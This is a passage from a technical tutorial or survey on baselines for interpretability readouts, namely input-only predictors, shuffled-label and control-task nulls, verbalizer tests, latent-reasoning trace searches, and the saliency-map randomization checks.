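For Carmen's puzzle, the majority predictor would name the most common product in the training set. Word counts include 10, 5, 3 and 8 but not how they pair up, so the total could be 70, 74 or 95. Embeddings in fixed slots may be enough for the linear trick above, though real word problems rarely keep their numbers in fixed slots. A strong language model can answer the question directly.

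Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used the simpler of these baselines. They trained linear probes to detect, for example, whether a character in a story had acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so always predicting the majority class scores 50%. For intention and duty, the probes approached 90% in the larger models. They also beat word counts, weighted to favor rare words, across most layers in three of the five models. The two exceptions were the smallest models, where the stories' vocabulary may account for much of the result. A small text model trained on the same labels would be a natural next baseline for the other three.

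The test becomes hard to interpret when the input-only predictor is very strong. Suppose Coconut computes 30 at its second latent thought, and a readout decodes this perfectly. A strong language model that sees only the question also predicts 30 every time, so the two tie. They would also tie if the readout had recovered the question from the activations and done the multiplication itself. A tie with such a strong predictor therefore doesn't support the claim that the readout recovered Coconut's computation, but it isn't evidence that the computation didn't happen.

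### Verbalizers against the prompt

Verbalizers are the readouts most vulnerable to this test, because they are strong language models themselves. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two of them. Patchscopes, which needs no training, copies one token's hidden state into a model that is reading a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and uses the model's continuation as the description. LIT, introduced in *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), inserts activations from a whole passage into a copy of the target model, which is trained on 16,732 examples to answer questions about those activations.

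Li and colleagues took six tasks from earlier work on verbalizers, such as naming a country's currency from activations produced by a phrase about the country. Their input-only predictor was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, given the phrase and the question as ordinary text with no examples (zero-shot). They counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

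| Task | Zero-shot, prompt only | LIT | Patchscopes | Zero-shot, reconstructed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food to country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Athlete to position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product to company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Star to constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
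| Mean | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, LIT did no better than zero-shot prompting, which uses only the prompt. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was right. With Ministral 8B, zero-shot prompting averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT had a statistically significant lead on both athlete tasks with Llama. That lead could reflect information in the activations, but LIT's training also taught it to answer briefly, which helps under a 20-token limit.

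The zero-shot model saw the prompt and LIT did not, which could make the comparison unfair. Li and colleagues addressed this with another test, reported in the last column of the table. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstructed prompts to an ordinary Llama and asked it the questions. It also averaged 0.64. The activations evidently preserve the prompt well enough for a verbalizer to recover the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. The experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but it shows that LIT's score gives no reason to think otherwise.

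Reconstruction was worse from a single token's activation. When the inverter was T5, a smaller model, the answers beat the full Patchscopes procedure on currencies and companies but fell well short of it on athletes and stars. Some facts about an athlete seem easier to read from a single activation than the athlete's name is.

Later work suggests that text inversion is even more capable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reconstruct text from Llama's activations, without telling it what questions would be asked. This inverter at first scored 0.411 on questions about the text, below the 0.516 of a LatentQA decoder built from Llama itself. Further training on preferences between reconstructions raised its score to about 0.61. LIT had scored only between 0.00 and 0.20 when Li and colleagues paired it with activations from a different model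 family, so crossing between families seems to depend heavily on the training method.

### Facts that only the target has learned

The information argument assumed one fixed model. If the weights can vary, activations depend on them as well as on the prompt, and may contain facts that no reader could infer from the prompt. To test for such facts, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each: country, food, drink, music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people, then prompted a verbalizer without that training to report the attributes from the target's activations.

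In the first version, the attributes fit the names, so a person with an Egyptian name is likely to come from Egypt. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for zero-shot prompting. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its mean over all six attributes fell from 33% to under 4%. When given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, LIT matched the original, stereotypical answers better than the shuffled ones. It was guessing from the names, so its accuracy on the first version is not evidence that it read the target's knowledge. Patchscopes still scored 24% on sports and 27% on games on the shuffled version, which Li and colleagues attribute to its many attempts at a short list of likely answers.

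The third version also invented the attributes, and every method scored 0.00 on every attribute. This result is less decisive than it looks, because a verbalizer may be unable to name an invented food that was absent from its training data, even if the activation identifies it perfectly. The shuffled version is the better test because all its answers are ordinary words.

The most damaging result came from reversing which model had been trained on the facts. Li and colleagues first trained both the target and the verbalizer on an enlarged set of invented facts. LIT then averaged 24% over the six attributes and Patchscopes 35%. They next paired the same verbalizer with a target that had not been trained on the facts. Accuracy should have collapsed, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Lucky guesses explain some of this accuracy, since the enlarged dataset had at most ten possible answers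 per attribute, but the verbalizers did just as well when the target had none of the facts.

An uninformed target is a very good control for any verbalizer because it removes only the fact the verbalizer is supposed to find, and leaves the prompt, the question and the verbalizer's own knowledge unchanged.

Li and colleagues worked mainly with question answering and models of about eight billion parameters, and mostly inverted activations from one layer. They reported the same trends on other kinds of tasks, but larger models may behave differently. They don't claim that verbalizers can never report privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They suggest that future tests use questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text.

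### The case for verbalizers

Pan and colleagues had already tried hiding part of the input, an instruction that told the target to pretend to be a famous person. GPT-4 read the rest of the conversation, while the verbalizer received only activations from the user's side. The verbalizer identified the person more often than this strong text-only predictor, by 2.7 percentage points on an easy list and 18.7 on a list containing only scientists. However, the instruction was still in the target's prompt, and attention could have carried the person's identity to the user's tokens. The result is good evidence that the verbalizer reads information from activations, but weaker evidence that it reads any reasoning.

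*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalizers, called activation oracles, on about a million examples. These included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the text before or after an activation. The paper then applied the oracles to fine-tuned models that had not been used to train them. One set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

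Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and prompts that contained only a name. On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, although every training mixture did about equally well. The oracles were trained only on the original models, which contained none of these facts, so accuracy above the guessing rate must come from the fine-tuned activations. Running the same oracle on the original model with the same names would measure that guessing rate directly.

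How much accuracy to expect is unclear. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes-or-no, accuracy was about 55%, little better than chance. The facts may therefore not have been firmly present in the activations. They were also not privileged in the strict sense, because anyone could have learned far more by asking the model open questions. An oracle is more useful when the model conceals what it knows, but even on the secret-keeping tasks, the best prompting methods matched or beat it in one of three cases.

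Text inversion is also a problem when oracles are put to practical use. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles came from paraphrasing nearby text, or from the oracle's own ability to answer the question. About 600,000 of the original million training examples ask for neighboring text, so the oracles were heavily trained on a similar task. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce the problem with different training questions. Another language model splits a written chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but might be answerable from its activations. The resulting oracles hallucinate somewhat less and give less vague answers. Researchers can measure how hard a question is to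 answer from the text by giving the first part to a strong model and scoring its answers.

### Shortcuts in two-hop questions

Input-only tests can also show when a model's answers are weak evidence, without any readout. The rival predictor can be the model itself, given only part of the question. In their study using the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, Yang and colleagues had to rule out lucky guesses and answers that a model merely associates with her name.

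To catch guesses, they removed specific information from each question, for instance by replacing a person's name with "the person", and asked the model to complete the sentence. If it still gave the right answer, they dropped the question for that model. To prevent associations, they searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose opening name and answer never appeared in the same document. In an earlier dataset of celebrity questions, 85% failed a similar check on a smaller collection.

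To estimate hidden reasoning, Yang and colleagues scored how often a model answered the combined question when it knew both separate facts. Averaged over models, the score on the remaining 7,232 questions was about a third of the score on a comparable set with the shortcuts left in. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored 7.6% overall, but 84.5% when the hidden step was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score mostly reflects questions with a year as the hidden step, which make up 96% of the dataset. The country score comes from only 166 questions, but GPT-4o achieved it without either shortcut, and it fits earlier evidence from Yang and colleagues that models reason in two steps for some types of relation and not others.

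### Plans and the raw observation

Researchers who look for plans inside game-playing agents also need to check how much the input alone can predict. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no built-in model of the game, but linear probes on its activations can predict its later moves, such as which way it will push a box from a given square. The board shows every wall, box and target, so a good enough solver could predict many of those moves from the board alone. The study therefore compares its probes with probes on the raw observation.

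Outperforming those probes shows that the agent has made its future moves easier to decode than they were from the board. The significance of this result depends on how much information the baseline receives. The agent's activation at one square may combine information from the whole board, while the raw observation at that square shows only whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. A small network trained on the full board to imitate the agent would be a stronger baseline. The stronger evidence for planning is that the researchers steered the agent by changing the plans they had found, which no predictor of its moves could do.

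### Building a task the predictor must fail

As it stands, Carmen's puzzle cannot distinguish a readout from a good solver that sees only the prompt. The 30 and the 40 each follow from the prompt by one multiplication, so a readout can at best tie with a strong language model.

One remedy is to move a number out of the prompt and into the weights. A researcher could make five copies of a model and teach each a different time that Carmen takes per crossword, from 10 to 14 minutes. The question then states only that she takes her usual time. For three crosswords, the correct first products are 30, 33, 36, 39 and 42. An input-only predictor receives the same question for all five copies, so its average accuracy across them cannot exceed 20%. The researcher should ask each copy how long Carmen takes per crossword, to confirm that it learned the fact, and should also run the readout on a copy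 that was not taught a time.

A readout that clearly beats 20% has used information from the target. It may still have decoded the learned time, 12, from the activations and multiplied it by 3 itself, because the information argument also applies when the learned time is counted as part of the input. The researcher can rule this out by choosing a readout that fails to produce 36 from the embeddings of 12 and 3.

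Conditional probing can then help show where Coconut does the multiplication. Let B be the model's hidden states over the question, and let φ(X) be the second latent thought. If a simple probe predicts the product better from B and φ(X) together than from B alone, the latent steps have made the product easier to read than it was when the question ended. If adding φ(X) doesn't improve the prediction, the latent thought may only repeat a product the model had already found.

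The target's mistakes provide another test that needs no fine-tuning. If a model answers Carmen's original question with 74, a solver will still output 30 and 40, but a readout that gives 34 and 40 has found steps that lead to the model's actual answer. Because mistakes can be predictable, the fair baseline is a text model trained on the target's past answers. In Bailey's problem, the model answered 140, the result of adding the $40 she received to the final $100 instead of subtracting it. A predictor trained on earlier examples of that error could produce the same wrong step from the question alone.

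## Shuffled labels, traces and inputs

A predictor given only the question shows how much of a readout's score the prompt could explain. Shuffling breaks the pairing between activations, questions and answers to test how much of the score remains. Shuffles are easy to run because they reuse existing data, but each kind tests a different claim.

| Items shuffled | What the shuffle preserves | What it breaks |
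|---|---|---|
| Labels across examples | Activations, and how common each label is | The link between an activation and its label |
| Traces across problems | Activations, and realistic solutions | The link between a solution and its question |
| Steps within a trace | The set of numbers or states | Their order |
| Words within a prompt | The vocabulary and all the numbers | Grammar, and which numbers go together |
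| Activations across prompts | The prompts, and the overall spread of activations | The link between a prompt and its own activations |

For a probe whose only input is activations, shuffling the labels is equivalent to shuffling the activations, because both change only which label is paired with which activation. The two shuffles differ for a verbalizer, because it also receives a written question.

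### Labels and the chance score

Shuffling the labels shows what score a procedure gives when there is nothing to find, which isn't always obvious. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, uses balanced accuracy and an overlap index, neither of which can fall below zero. Chance alone therefore makes both positive, so the study compares each score with its average over 10,000 shuffles.

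In their work on social judgments, Yu and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near the 50% chance rate. They also trained probes on 64 random mixtures of the numbers in each hidden state. The original probes generally beat these too, which suggests that the labels depend on particular directions in the hidden state. However, the original probes use the full hidden state and so have many more weights to fit, which could account for some of their lead.

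A shuffled-label score can also make a result look better than it is. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a small transformer on Go positions with written commentary. They added a loss that trained the commentary's hidden states to predict which of ten bins contained the win rate calculated by the Go engine KataGo. Accuracy was 81.1% with the true labels and 16.0% after training on shuffled ones. But 56% of the positions fall in the two most extreme bins, so always guessing the more common of those two should score at least 28%. The readout's accuracy is still far above 28%, but that is a fairer baseline than 16%. In a two-class experiment on mathematical proofs, their shuffled run scored 41%, so a single shuffle can score well away from chance.

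The null must also use the same readout as the real test. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026) decodes behavior from images of brain activity and shuffles the behavior within each recording session 1,000 times. The paper calls this baseline conservative because shuffled trials still share the task's timing. But the baseline uses a simple linear decoder on the shuffled data, while the score it is compared with comes from a more elaborate model on the real data. The elaborate model might have picked up more of the shared timing in the shuffled data than the linear decoder did.

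### Control tasks

A probe may score well because it learned the task from its training labels, not because the activations contain the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it was an adjective in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and defined

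selectivity = task accuracy − control-task accuracy.

The results for the first layer of ELMo show why accuracy alone isn't enough.

| Probe | Task accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it can also learn an almost arbitrary mapping from words to labels. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't help here.

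Control tasks and permutation tests both use random labels, but only control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize. A control task gives each word one random tag and keeps it throughout, so a probe that memorizes the tag for "run" gets it right again in the test sentences. In a permutation test, "run" may be tagged as an adjective in one sentence and a verb in the next. A large network can still memorize the training set, but its test accuracy stays at chance because those labels don't help it on new sentences. Yu and colleagues' shuffled-label result near 50% therefore doesn't show how much their probes could memorize.

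For arithmetic, a researcher could give each pair of factors a fixed random product, so that every puzzle multiplying 10 by 3 has the label 56. A probe that learned these random products as accurately as the real ones could have memorized the real ones too. The control task's test set must contain pairs that also occur in training, because memorization cannot help with new pairs and accuracy on them falls to chance. Testing the real task on new pairs is therefore a simpler way to rule out a memorized multiplication table.

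A probe can be highly selective even when it does the multiplication itself. The linear classifier described earlier, which multiplies two numbers by adding a score for each, gets real products right but can't reproduce a table of random ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property, but here the representation would encode only the factors.

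Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole approach. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because it is part of knowing a language. They also point out that control tasks remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same label in the control. They would use the most accurate probe available, which makes sense for measuring information. But testing whether the model, rather than the probe, computed the result still requires measuring what the probe can do by itself.

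Another objection disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy drops substantially when the probe is applied to a randomly initialized model, so the score also depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence. Their linear probe reached 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second, and 75.7% with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. They use this dependence to compare layers. The first layer is slightly better for tagging, but the second is more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

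The practical gap between the two camps may be small. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' information gain have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy. With their usual measures, the two criteria ranked probes quite differently, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.16, but switching between accuracy and cross-entropy changed the rankings about as much. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. It measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the activations, including the bits needed to store anything the probe memorizes.

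### Searching for borrowed traces

Dilgren and Wiegreffe shuffled whole solutions. Their backtracking search works from the answer back to the question, using the ten highest-ranked tokens at each position. For Carmen's puzzle it runs as follows:

1. Arrange the gold trace as a graph in which 10 and 3 lead to 30, 5 and 8 lead to 40, and 30 and 40 lead to 70.
2. Check that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If the model answered correctly, it always is.
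3. Look for 30 and 40 at the latent positions.
4. Look for the operands of each number at some earlier position. The 10 and 3 must come before a 30, and the 5 and 8 before a 40.
5. Count the trace as found if every number has a place.

A looser version also accepts operands that appear in the question but not in the latent thoughts. Both versions ignore plus and times signs, which the models rarely encode, and let the token 5 stand for 0.5. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also accepted other correct solutions, so each problem had between one and ten gold traces, with a median of five.

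When numbers from the question were allowed, the search found a gold trace in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. It found at least one of the five borrowed traces of the same length only 2% to 8% of the time.

Without the question numbers, the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 93% to 65%. For the other three models (Coconut on Llama and both versions of CODI), it falls from 65–71% to 8–17%. These models generally store results but not operands. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, at \$5 for every 4 yogurts. CODI's first latent thought points to 60 and its third to 15, the number of four-packs, but the question's numbers are mostly missing. The drop means that the higher figure for these models depends almost entirely on finding intermediate results, and a two-step problem has only one. It is not evidence against the calculation, because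 the model can attend to the numbers in the question without copying them.

One or two intermediate results can turn up by luck. Suppose the decoded lists together cover a quarter of the integers from 1 to 100, and an unrelated trace has two intermediates drawn evenly from that range. Suppose also that its operands count as found. The lists then contain both intermediates with probability (1/4)² = 1/16, or about 6%. The chance that they contain both intermediates for at least one of five such traces is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%.

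The random baseline depends heavily on the length of the trace. On the same assumptions, the best of five traces would succeed 76% of the time with one intermediate, but only 2% of the time with four. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share of gold traces found falls from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for longer traces, but 38% at five steps could be stronger evidence than 99% at two. Reporting the random baseline separately for each length would show whether it is.

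The measured 2% to 8% is well below the hypothetical 28%, but the search rules may account for some of the difference. Borrowed traces end in another problem's answer, so most will fail if they must also pass the check at the answer position, while the gold trace of a correctly answered problem passes automatically. The numbers in the question create a similar imbalance, since Carmen's question supplies all four operands of her own trace but few of the operands in someone else's. A fairer comparison would waive both requirements for borrowed traces and score only the intermediates.

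The check at the answer position also affects the results for wrong answers. The search found a gold trace in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat the contrast with correct answers as their main evidence that the models solve problems step by step. But the search could succeed only when the correct answer was among the top ten tokens, which was true in only 46.5% to 56.0% of the wrong cases. Within those cases, the rate must have been between 43% and 77%, much closer to the rate for correct answers. The latent thoughts seem to contain many of the right numbers even when the model answers incorrectly. This supports the claim that one can decode the steps, but weakens the claim that finding them explains the answer.

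Some errors instead make the models look less interpretable than they are. One model added three numbers in a single step where the known solutions used two, and another trace failed because the model appeared to represent 30% as 30 instead of 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore see their rates as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are.

### Making the borrowed traces harder to beat

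A restricted shuffle swaps traces only between problems that are similar in some chosen way. Any of the invented traces below could replace Carmen's. Each row keeps the restrictions of the row above and adds one.

| Restriction | Borrowed trace | Outlook in Carmen's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps | 240 × 3 = 720, 150 × 4 = 600, 720 + 600 = 1,320 | Numbers far too large |
| Similar-sized numbers | 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21, 24 + 21 = 45 | 45 is an unlikely candidate answer |
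| Same final answer | 4 × 5 = 20, 10 × 5 = 50, 20 + 50 = 70 | 70 passes, 20 is there twice, only 50 remains |

Matching the final answer is the hardest test of the three. It removes the true trace's automatic advantage at the answer position, and it also addresses an explanation that the looser shuffles miss. The model might have reached 70 by some other route, with its latent thoughts merely pointing to numbers that often accompany 70 in grade-school problems. If Carmen's 30 and 40 still beat 20 and 50, 10 and 60, and other common ways of reaching 70, the lists contain the particular split that her question requires. Few test problems will share both her answer and her number of steps, but the much larger training set has plenty of solutions to borrow. Matching the operands as well would be too strict, because many of the borrowed traces would then contain 30 and 40.

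*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to training data. It trains models on a teacher's choices between pairs of words and looks for gains on a target task. A plain shuffle of the choices can change how often each word is chosen, so a gain might come from word frequency. A stricter control keeps exactly the same collection of chosen words, matches the prompts' difficulty, and disagrees with the teacher on half the prompts. This control works well for measuring the size of a gap, but it doesn't fit the earlier formula for p-values because the teacher's real choices could never be one of the draws. It may also be impossible to build for some datasets, while a plain shuffle is always possible.

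### Reordering steps and words

Shuffling the steps within a trace tests claims about their order. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models the sentences of a written solution as a path through activation space that switches between a few regimes. On the real order, this switching model predicts better than a single linear model. Shuffling each solution's sentence vectors made the advantage negative in every setting. For the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one dataset, the advantage in explained variance fell from +0.088 to −0.165. This drop is not very surprising, since almost any path that changes gradually becomes unpredictable in random order. The switching model's advantage on the real order is more informative, because a linear model can already exploit gradual change.

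Shuffling values cannot test a statistic that ignores their order. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) scores a written solution by its peak instability, which stays the same when the values are reordered. The paper therefore applies its shuffles mainly to scores that depend on timing, such as the peak within a limited window.

The backtracking search has a similar weakness on Carmen's puzzle. If question numbers count as operands, the search succeeds whenever a 30 and a 40 appear before the answer. Neither depends on the other, so every ordering of the seven latent positions passes. If the operands must appear in the latent thoughts, order matters. Counting only the numbers in the earlier table, Latent 0 must come before at least one of Latent 1 and Latent 5, which happens in two-thirds of random orders, and Latent 3 must come before Latent 4, which happens in half. A third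 of random orders would therefore still pass. A good score on this puzzle is weak evidence of sequential reasoning, so a test of order should focus on problems like Terry's, where 15 depends on 60.

Shuffling the words of the prompt keeps 10, 5, 3 and 8 but removes the information about which numbers to multiply. If Coconut still produced 30 and 40, it would probably be relying on a habit such as multiplying numbers in the positions most often multiplied in the training data. If the products disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, since a model may simply fail on scrambled text. Swapping only the 3 and the 8 avoids this problem and creates a counterfactual prompt whose products are 80 and 15. A check that takes even less compute keeps the original prompt and searches its activations for those mispaired products. The numbers shown for the latent positions include neither 80 nor 15, although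 80 ranks tenth at the answer position.

### Mismatched pairs

Researchers can also give a readout activations from the wrong source. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) trains a small model to imitate language-model agents, using vectors that represent the agents' written analyses. Its control swaps these vectors only between agents on the same date and in the same round, then retrains the small model. The swap preserves what the agents had in common that day and removes only the link between each vector and its agent. The score fell by 4.5 points when the model predicted one step at a time from recorded history. It rose by about half a point when the model continued from its own predictions, so the individual analyses helped only in the first setting.

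Ananthula and Kumarappan tested a classifier that used a model's hidden states on an explanation to predict whether Lean, a program that checks proofs, would accept the proof. It scored 100%. They then paired valid proofs with explanations of why a proof fails, and invalid proofs with approving explanations. The classifier's predictions matched the explanation every time and the proof in only 1% of cases. Its perfect score evidently came from the wording of the explanations, which they had sampled from small pools of paraphrases, and was not evidence that the model had checked any proof.

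A shuffle of this kind would be especially useful for the similarity scores in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. The paper compares latent thoughts with the hidden states at the end of each written step, and concludes that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed encodings of the steps. In one test, the logit lens ranked a correct token first 38% of the time, which the paper describes only as better than random. Random guessing among more than a hundred thousand tokens almost never succeeds, so the tokens from the same step of another problem would be a better baseline.

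The paper also fitted a linear map from latent thoughts to written-step states, using 1,000 problems. The fitted map's cosine similarity was 0.61 higher than that of the baseline, an identity map that leaves each latent thought unchanged. But the paper's plots show the two kinds of vector in separate regions before mapping, so a map could gain much of that 0.61 by moving every latent thought to the middle of the other region, whichever problem it came from. To test this, a researcher could pair each latent thought with the same-numbered step of a different problem, refit the map and score it again. Only the gain over that score would show that a latent thought encodes its own problem's step.

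The paper's main structural measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which checks whether problems that lie close together in one set of vectors also lie close together in the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The paper gives no baseline for it, although zero is the wrong reference point for small samples. For two unrelated clouds of Gaussian vectors, expected CKA is roughly

D/(D + n),

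where n is the number of examples and D is the effective number of dimensions over which the vectors spread. The paper used batches of 64 steps, and hidden states in its largest models have 4,096 dimensions. If the vectors spread evenly over only 64 of these, unrelated clouds would score about 0.5. If they used all 4,096, the score would be about 0.98. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the actual bias could be larger or smaller, but shuffling the rows of one set and recomputing CKA would measure it directly.

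## How saliency maps failed against random networks

Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and leaves the data unshuffled. If a readout gives much the same result with random weights as with trained ones, the result doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The best-known use of this test is in image recognition, where it discredited some popular saliency methods and started an argument that has lasted eight years.

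### Why the maps looked right

A saliency map is an image, the same size as the input, that shows how much each pixel mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S(x) is the network's score for "bird" on image x. It gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes.

Gradient maps look like static, so researchers developed methods with cleaner output. Guided Backpropagation, one of the cleanest, sends the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. Given a photograph of a bird, it produces a crisp drawing of the bird.

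The saliency map looks right because the viewer already knows where the bird is and expects an accurate classifier to rely on that part of the image. However, nobody has a record of the pixels the network relied on, so there is nothing to check the map against.

### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps of the same images from randomized networks. The largest experiment used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. Others used smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

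"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights in two ways. Cascading randomization started at the output layer and worked down, taking Inception from fully trained to fully random in 17 stages. Independent randomization changed one layer at a time and kept the others trained, to find which layers a map depends on.

They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways: rank correlation of the signed pixel values, rank correlation of their absolute values, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

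| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's features by their gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
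| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each ReLU | No change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | No change |

A bug in the code partly caused the last two results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that it had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomized, but they did reproduce the insensitivity to later layers. Adebayo and colleagues also showed virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps of a bone X-ray from a trained network and a completely random one, though the bug may have affected that example too.

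### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which they could only do by memorizing them. This test takes more compute than the shuffled-label tests of probes described earlier, which retrain only the probe.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, as did those from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input also kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones, although they came from networks that had learned no connection between a digit's shape and its label.

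### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training, so it is an input-only predictor in the sense used earlier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. It most closely matched those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had responded least to randomization.

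A very small network shows how a map can trace edges without any learning. Suppose the network applies one 3 × 3 filter w across the image, puts each result through a ReLU and adds everything up to give an output l. Let a be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ a₍ᵢ₊ₖ, ⱼ₊ₘ₎ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1.

The gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform part of the image they are all in the same state, so the map is flat. Near an edge some are on and some are off, so the map changes there, even if the filter is random.

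### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) derives what Guided Backpropagation does in a random network with one convolutional layer. The network has N random filters wᵢ, each with a random output weight vᵢ. A filter is active on a small image patch y if wᵢ·y > 0. The ordinary gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active filters. Since vᵢ is negative as often as positive, the terms largely cancel and leave noise.

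Guided Backpropagation drops the terms with negative vᵢ. Each remaining filter points partly in the direction of y, because otherwise it would not be active, and in every other direction the filters cancel out. If the weights have standard deviation c and N is large, the average is

(1/N) Σ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ 1[wᵢ·y > 0] ≈ (c²/2π) y/‖y‖,

where the bracket is 1 for active filters and 0 for the rest. The result is the patch itself, apart from its scale. Putting the patches together approximately recovers the image, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

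The recovery depends on the patches being small. A random convolutional network with 256 filters recovered a photograph of a cat, but a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise.

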